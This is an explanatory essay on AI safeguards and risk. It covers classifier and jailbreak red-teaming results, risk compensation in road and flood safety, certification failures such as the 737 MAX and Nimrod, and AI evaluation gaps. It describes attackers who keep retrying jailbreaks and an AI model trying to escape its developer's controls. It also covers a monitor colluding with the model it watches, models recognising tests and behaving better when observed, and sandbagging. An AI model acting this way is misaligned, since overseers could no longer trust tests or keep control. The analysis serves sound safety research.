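*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, summarises Anthropic's results: the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In the residual risk formula, e was therefore about 95% for those attacks. The classifiers added 24% to the computation needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

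Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe several later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic, where they all work, paid people to look for methods of getting the model to answer eight questions about such weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

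| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Real requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads requests and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first, full check if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version. Its first check is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity and takes almost no computation to run. If the probe detects something suspicious, a separate classifier also checks the conversation, and the system combines their scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked better.

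The fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in safety is harder to measure because successes were so few. If the production version were no better than the earlier design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Tests by a company's own paid programme can also miss weaknesses. Nobody in the programme found a way to get all eight answers in similar detail from the third version in the table, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

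### The effort an attacker needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures a safeguard's strength by how long an expert needs to defeat it. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a public method needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's protection against biological misuse. Defeating the second model's protection took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

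The testers nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The strongest defences often covered biological misuse and little else, and some recent models could be jailbroken with simple, publicly available methods. The amount of work a developer had put into safeguards mattered most, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may already be a less dependable measure of safeguard strength.

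Seven hours would deter a bored teenager and might defeat someone with little technical skill, but it is a small obstacle to a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. The institute argues that safeguards can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most criminals cannot yet use it. That period is useful only if governments prepare during it.

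### Chance errors and attackers who keep trying

A tsunami does not look for the weakest part of a sea wall, and an honest user who accidentally asks for something dangerous usually gives up when the model refuses. A safeguard that stops 99% of such accidents removes 99% of the harm. An attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

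1 − (0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after 69 attempts and reaches about 95% after 300. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts would reduce the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, but a computer that made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

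Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an identical request may get the same refusal every time, in which case 63% is too high. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 63%, and may do so quickly. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best safeguard let through 3% of harmful requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another. One of their weaker filters stopped every prompt of one type and none of another. A safeguard's miss rate therefore depends on which weaknesses the adversary chooses to test.

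In Anthropic's tests, the successes were not spread evenly over the attempts. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, so the average of one success per 198,000 queries is a poor guide to what a skilled and patient person could do. That person could also publish the method, and thousands of others would then succeed at the first attempt until the developer fixed the problem.

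Developers that run their own models can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

Without a ban, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. The calculation overstates the protection if the attacker can open new accounts or practise unobserved on a similar open-weight model.

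An AI model that tries to escape its developer's controls, like those behind the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, is also a persistent adversary. It can make many attempts very quickly, but the developer can shut it down after detecting one. If a monitor detects half of the failed attempts and staff shut the model down the first time, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. This estimate assumes that the monitor's chance of detecting one attempt doesn't depend on whether it missed others. A monitor built on the same model might have the same blind spots and miss every attempt. The two might also collude, which is one of the seven conditions on Dung and Mai's list.

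## Whether people take more risk when they feel protected

Tests of a safeguard usually show how much harm it prevents if people don't change their behavior. Once people know about the safeguard, they may drive faster, build closer to a river or check an AI system's work less carefully. Researchers have studied this effect most in road safety, where deaths are easy to count.

### Four sizes of offset

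Suppose engineers expect a new device to save 100 lives a year. If drivers drive as they did before, it saves all 100 and there is no offset. If they drive a little faster and it saves only 60, the offset is partial, at 40%. If they drive so much faster that it saves nobody, the offset is full, at 100%. If 20 more people die each year than before, the offset is more than full, at 120%.

lives saved = expected lives saved × (1 − offset)

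Only an offset above 100% makes the device harmful overall. An offset of 40% means it does less good than the engineers promised, and a full offset means the money was probably wasted. A full offset can also hide a shift in who gets hurt, as when the device saves drivers but their faster driving kills pedestrians. People may even become more careful, which makes the offset negative. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) places responses on a similar scale and includes real cases outside the range from none to full.

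One theory predicts that people will nearly always cancel out the benefit of a safety measure by taking more risk. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that the psychologist Gerald Wilde believed people compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, then adjust their behaviour until the two match. On this view, only a measure that changes how much risk people will accept can improve safety for long. Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while the roads felt dangerous, then returned to their old level within a year. But this shows only that extra caution wears off, and Wilde's theory also implies that even good seat belts should save no lives.

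### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, so driving would have had to become 20% more dangerous to cancel the benefit.

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded to safety rules by taking more risk, which roughly cancelled the benefit. He used data from before the rules to estimate how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and the long-term trend, then projected the rate forward and compared it with actual deaths. The rules seemed to have made no difference. Fewer people died inside cars, but more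 pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

Peltzman explained this with ordinary economics. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive quickly, and a device that makes crashes less deadly makes driving fast less dangerous for them. The theory does not predict how much faster they will drive. David Henderson, who heard Peltzman present his first results, points out in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that the time drivers save is itself a benefit. Pedestrians do not share in that benefit.

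Peltzman's projection is the weak part of the study, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that he had combined deaths that should have been separate and had used poor proxies for some of what he wanted to measure. After correcting the model, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

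Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used data up to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved in cars.

In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, but he still defended the theory and noted that his critics mostly dispute the size of the offset.

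### Seat belt laws

Laws requiring seat belt use offer a better test, because different places passed them at different times. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if more pedestrians and cyclists die after such a law passes, a likely reason is that drivers have become less careful.

Some early studies found evidence that drivers take more risk when they wear seat belts. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in January 1983. According to Vrolix, researchers found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though they warned that something else might have caused the increases. A study of American states by William Evans and John Graham found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

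Those increases offset only part of the lives saved, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people a year died in cars in the United States, and about 5,000 died on foot, on bicycles or on motorcycles. An 8% fall in deaths inside cars saves 2,800 lives a year. Even if deaths outside cars rose by 14.3% everywhere, that would add about 700 deaths a year, a quarter of the number saved.

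Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), doubted that there had been any increase. They thought earlier studies of belt use had confused cause and effect. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, using data on actual belt use in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

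They found that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year, with no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 30% to 60% to cancel that gain, and a rise that large would be hard to miss.

The government had expected the same increase to save 5,536 lives. Its estimate may simply have been too high. Part of the shortfall could also be due to more careless driving that killed drivers and their passengers, which a count of pedestrian deaths would not detect.

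*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5–9%, and the main estimates again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. However, most of the estimates that weighted states by population showed a rise in deaths outside cars after states tightened an existing law. Riskier driving could therefore still offset a small part of the laws' benefit, but it is very unlikely to offset all of it.

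*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that such rules together prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. These figures are weaker evidence against risk compensation than they look, because the agency calculates how many more people would have died if the same crashes had happened in older cars. If safer cars led people to crash more often, deaths avoided in the extra crashes would count as lives saved. But about 36,000 people died on US roads in 2019, so that year's benefit would have been cancelled only if people drove more than twice as dangerously as they would have without the standards. Nothing in the seat belt studies suggests a reaction near that size.

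### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. They did well on test tracks. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers then randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with and without the new brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Because the assignment was random, a difference in accidents between the two groups is unlikely to reflect different kinds of driver.

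The anti-lock brakes did not reduce accidents. Wilde, whose theory the study tested, reports in his book *Target Risk* that the fleet had 747 accidents in the three years, and that taxis with the brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers identified six ways drivers offset the extra safety, including paying less attention and overestimating what the brakes could do.

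NHTSA found no such reaction in the United States. It lent six cars fitted with recording instruments to ordinary drivers for two months each, with anti-lock brakes for one month and without them for the other. The type of brake had no significant effect on how they drove. A month may be too short for a driver to learn what the brakes allow, whereas the Munich drivers had years. Taxi drivers, unlike most people in borrowed cars, also earn more if they drive faster.

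In American records of accidents on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase could happen without anybody driving recklessly, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room.

Vrolix reports that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful. A driver notices better brakes at every junction and can use them to go faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until there is a crash. The distinction isn't absolute, though. Econlib cites a study of NASCAR racing in which a head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents per race went up. The drivers still ended up much safer, even though racing gives them an unusually strong reason to turn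 safety into speed.

### Helmets and masks

Bicycle helmets show how a real psychological effect can make little difference to injuries. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to do a computer gambling task while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risks, even though the helmet gave them no protection against losing.

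Injury data from cyclists are better evidence than a computer task. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a systematic review of meta-analyses, describes one analysis whose result barely changed after adjusting for possible risk compensation. The review concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, though it remains unclear whether that change helps or hurts. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites individual studies with conflicting results. Helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed in one study, while in another, men, but not women, rode faster with them.

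Walker also suggested in 2007 that motorists pass closer to a cyclist who wears a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* reanalysed his data and found no link between helmets and cars passing within a metre. Walker was the only cyclist in the data, so neither conclusion is very secure.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials worried that masks would make people careless about washing their hands and keeping their distance. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau examined the evidence in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020). They found 22 systematic reviews of masks and respiratory infections. Six experiments in those reviews, covering more than 2,000 households, had also recorded hand hygiene. People given masks did not wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. None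 of the six measured whether people kept their distance.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection. But Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, kept further away from others than people without masks did. Garza and colleagues think that choosing one precaution freely leads people to take others. A simpler explanation is that cautious people are more likely both to wear masks and to keep their distance.

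### The levee effect

Flood defences can change behaviour on a much larger scale. A levee, or flood bank, keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind it. When a flood exceeds the levee, it can destroy far more as a result. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a river floods a town once every ten years on average and destroys $100 million of property each time, for an average loss of $10 million a year. A levee reduces the frequency to once in 200 years. If nobody builds anything new, the average loss falls to $0.5 million a year. If the property at risk grows to $1 billion, the average loss is $5 million a year, half of what it was before the levee, but each flood destroys ten times as much. If it grows to $2 billion, the average loss is back to $10 million a year. Beyond that, the levee has increased the average loss.

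New Orleans is the best-known example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees and floodwalls. According to *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), by the planning scholar Raymond Burby, the Army Corps of Engineers calculated that 79% of the project's benefits would come from new development that the levees made possible, and only 21% from protecting existing property. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the defences, flooded about 80% of the city and killed more than a thousand people.

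Burby called this the safe development paradox, because federal efforts to make dangerous land safer had increased the potential for catastrophe. The 79% figure also shows that the government expected the development and counted it as the main reason to build the levees. It doesn't show that New Orleans would have been better off without levees, which also protected existing residents and kept out smaller floods for decades.

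The road, the police and fear limit how much faster a driver who feels safe can go, and the driver can slow down again tomorrow. The amount of property behind a levee can grow twentyfold, and a city can't easily move once people have built it. The driver is also in the car when it crashes, whereas a property developer may have sold the houses and left decades before the flood, while the residents and the federal government pay for the damage. Road deaths happen a few at a time, so people notice when a road becomes more dangerous, but people behind a levee get no such warning until thousands of homes flood at once.

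Burby wanted local governments to plan for hazards and enforce building codes, which would limit what people put at risk behind a levee. He did not conclude that governments should stop building defences.

### The safety driver in Tempe

People who supervise a machine can become less vigilant because it usually works. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a person to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if necessary.

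The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

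Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

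So the company relied on the operator to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and the operator relied on the car. One crash can't show how often this happens or whether the test cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

### Evidence from AI users and developers

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still trusted some wrong answers. A warning on a doubtful answer can evidently make people more careful, but it might also make them trust the answers that carry no warning.

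Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that an automated check can weaken a human one. They studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the system, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the drop. The comparison also does not measure whether patients did better or worse when the AI was switched on.

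People also change how they supervise AI coding agents as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its Claude Code agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to checking more selectively, which isn't necessarily less safe.

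None of these three studies measured the kind of offset Cohen and Einav looked for. That would require comparing total harm with and without a safeguard after people had time to adjust to it. A developer could copy the Munich design by giving a security scanner to randomly chosen teams of programmers, then counting the flaws in the software that each team released. Catastrophic misuse would be much harder to study this way because it does not cause regular deaths that researchers could count.

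Developers cite safeguards when they expand access. In September 2022 OpenAI removed the waiting list for its image generator DALL·E and pointed to more robust filters and new ways of detecting misuse. The company had tightened restrictions on ChatGPT because of concerns about users' mental health, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that new tools would allow it to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." In 2025 developers released several models with heightened safeguards as a precaution, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May.

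These cases show that safeguards influence deployment decisions, as good safeguards should, but not how much additional use the safeguards caused. OpenAI might have opened DALL·E to everyone that autumn anyway, since competitors were already offering image generators.

### What predicts a large offset

The traffic safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four tests for when people will "use up" additional safety. In Vrolix's summary, the tests are whether people notice the measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and are free to do so. Another list in Vrolix's review adds that people react more to measures with larger effects.

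By these tests, most users of a chatbot are unlikely to compensate for a filter against weapons misuse, because they rarely trigger it and may not know it exists. The company that installed the filter knows what it is for, has a commercial reason to expand use, and can often do so without anyone's permission. A study of ordinary users could therefore miss a large offset caused by the company. Programmers are more likely to compensate for security scanners and automatic code reviewers, because they see these tools at work and save time by trusting them.

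Who bears the harm also affects how much risk people take. Wilde reports that the Munich taxi company later made its drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records. Accidents then fell sharply in taxis with either kind of brake. An AI company pays for some of the failures its customers notice, but it could not pay for a catastrophe, and most of the victims would be people who had never used its products.

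How much exposure a safeguard makes possible may matter most. A company with enough computing power can respond to a safeguard by running twenty times as many copies of a model, whereas drivers can't respond to a seat belt by driving twenty times as far. That makes frontier AI more like building behind a levee than driving with a seat belt, at least where the safeguard persuades the company to expand. A regulator who accepted an imperfect safeguard could also limit exposure, as Burby recommended for flood plains. For instance, the regulator could approve a model for a stated number of users or amount of internal work and require a new review before the company exceeded that limit.

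## Whether tests and approvals show that a system is safe

A regulator who approves a model for a limited number of users still has to judge whether it is safe enough for them. That judgment depends on tests and documents, which can mislead. A test may miss the danger. The developer may supply most of the evidence, or change the product after the regulator has approved it. People may also start to treat completing the paperwork as the goal.

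Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems submitted for approval are dangerous. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones, 920 systems will be approved, and 20 of them, about 2%, will be dangerous. If it catches only 20%, 980 will be approved, and 80 of them, about 8%, will be dangerous. That is hardly better than the 10% among untested systems, but the public sees the same approval with either test.

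### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. In October 2018 one crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and in each accident a faulty sensor set it off repeatedly.

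The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some certification work on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification by 2016, including plans that covered MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the main factors behind the failure included pressure to deliver aircraft quickly and conflicted representation, since the employees who represented the FAA worked for Boeing.

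Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not know about the change.

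According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, government auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that weaknesses in those procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee reasonably took as evidence that the rules were flawed.

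The FAA also had a chance to reconsider. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened about three months later.

In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who do certification work for the FAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical systems and consider how pilots realistically respond to alerts, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* explains that the agency now treats a design change as "major" if it would appreciably affect an airliner's airworthiness.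 The FAA still delegates certification work but supervises it more closely. It planned to carry out 13 of the auditors' 14 recommendations between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, two to five years after the law passed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed and touched a hot duct. The design flaws that made this possible dated from modifications in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

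The aircraft's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, should have exposed these flaws. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The fire hazard was among those that remained. A Ministry of Defence team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

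Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw the safety case as a form to complete. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss, so he criticized how people had used safety cases. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he warned that people take false comfort from complexity, compliance and consensus.

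The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, and created an independent authority for military airworthiness. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, keeps the regulator organisationally separate from the people who prepare a case and requires regular review throughout an aircraft's life. It deliberately provides no template that somebody could fill in without much thought. Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents renamed "Risk Cases", to discourage people from assuming that they would find an aircraft safe, but the manual still calls them safety cases.

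### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the main water pumps failed at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open while control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators, unaware that cooling water was escaping, reduced the emergency supply, and the core partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on health.

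The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that because years had passed without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It also found that the industry and its regulator equated meeting the rules with being safe.

Engineers had studied dramatic accidents, such as the break of a huge cooling pipe, and assumed that smaller ones needed little attention. But small equipment failures are more common, and they often develop slowly enough that the outcome depends on what the operators do. Training had not prepared the operators for a confusing combination of such failures.

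Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system had noticed operators elsewhere mistakenly turning off emergency cooling and urged that operators receive clear instructions, but none followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that once the NRC had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could license an individual plant without resolving the problem.

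After the accident, the NRC strengthened operator training and emergency planning. It placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and required plants to report significant events immediately. The industry set up a body to police itself, and plants began to share what they learned from operating problems.

### The gap between AI tests and use

An aircraft's flight test closely resembles ordinary flying, but AI developers have no equivalent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. The hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases had the same problem.

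Even in ordinary programming, work can pass its tests and still not be usable. In August 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI agents, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. Its code passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Some of it lacked documentation or adequate tests. Newer models are far more capable, but an automated test still measures only what its designers thought to check.

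A developer can also widen the gap after testing by giving the same model access to files, payment systems or other agents, or by allowing it to work for days without approval. Even if the model's weights have not changed, the earlier results come from a system that could do much less.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, list closing the gap between tested and real-world reliability among the priorities for AI agents. They also report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, which can make the oversight hard for people to understand or verify. Boeing's engineers had colleagues at the FAA who could question them, and a developer that uses one model to evaluate another also needs some way to check the evaluating model.

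### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

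A safety test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), the company reported in September 2025 that the model had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, and that it generally behaved unusually well when it did. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

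The problem soon affected outside testers too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. By July, Casper and Mindermann were calling behaviour that undermines oversight a major practical challenge to safety testing.

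A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Then

measured misbehaviour = m × (1 − r)

If a model misbehaves 2% of the time but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true one. Running more tests of the same kind makes them more confident in the wrong number. They need tests that look more like real use, or evidence from inside the model or from its deployment. A model may recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested is not enough.

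### Showing that an ability is absent

Finding one example of a dangerous ability proves that a model has it, but failing to find one proves much less. If a model does something dangerous in 0.3% of uses, 1,000 randomly chosen tests still have about a 5% chance of missing it every time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

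3 ÷ n

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they are not when attackers choose the requests or the model recognises tests.

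Abilities are even harder to rule out, because a model may fail a test only because it lacked good instructions, suitable tools or enough computing power. An attacker who can retrain an open-weight model may bring out an ability that ordinary questions never revealed. Casper and Mindermann therefore want testers to retrain such models to be harmful before release, to see the worst the models could do. They also warn of "sandbagging", in which a model that detects a test performs below its abilities.

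Some arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability are also going out of date. Casper and Mindermann report that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some measures of biological and chemical misuse. In some critical software, new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found by more than 1,000%. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer must argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted.

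### How to build and challenge a safety case

A safety case puts such an argument in writing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an imaginary model that might help with cyberattacks. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". It divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

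Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. They may argue that a claim is false, question the quality of the evidence, or accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows from it.

In one part of the example, the developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its evidence includes a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure. The defeater is a finding that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. Given that finding, the test no longer shows what would happen in a real emergency, when shutting the model down would anger customers and cost money.

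Suppose detection takes three days, reviewing the safety case takes another three, and the shutdown takes one. These steps use all seven days, so if managers argue for even one more day, the seven-day claim becomes false. The developer could run unannounced drills, give one person the authority to shut the model down, or promise only a deadline it can meet.

The weakness affects other parts of the case. The developer claims that a new attack would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because no past attack has exceeded that amount in the week after its detection. A slower shutdown could let the damage continue for longer than a week. Past attacks may also be a poor guide now that AI finds so many more vulnerabilities. Barrett and colleagues invented the details of their example and deliberately left gaps in it, but a real reviewer would ask the same questions.

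Evidence should also change how confident people are in a claim. Assurance 2.0 compares their confidence before and after they consider the evidence. If engineers are 98% sure that an aircraft is safe before they write a thousand-page safety case, and 99% sure afterward, the work has raised their confidence by one percentage point. The Nimrod's safety case added little because people already believed that the aircraft was safe.

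Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in the whole argument. They found that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true, required about 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

With 95% confidence in each of seven parts, an argument would have about a 70% chance of being entirely right. An argument with 100 parts would have about a 50% chance even with 99.3% confidence in each. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise these probabilities, because the claim would still have support if one of them failed.

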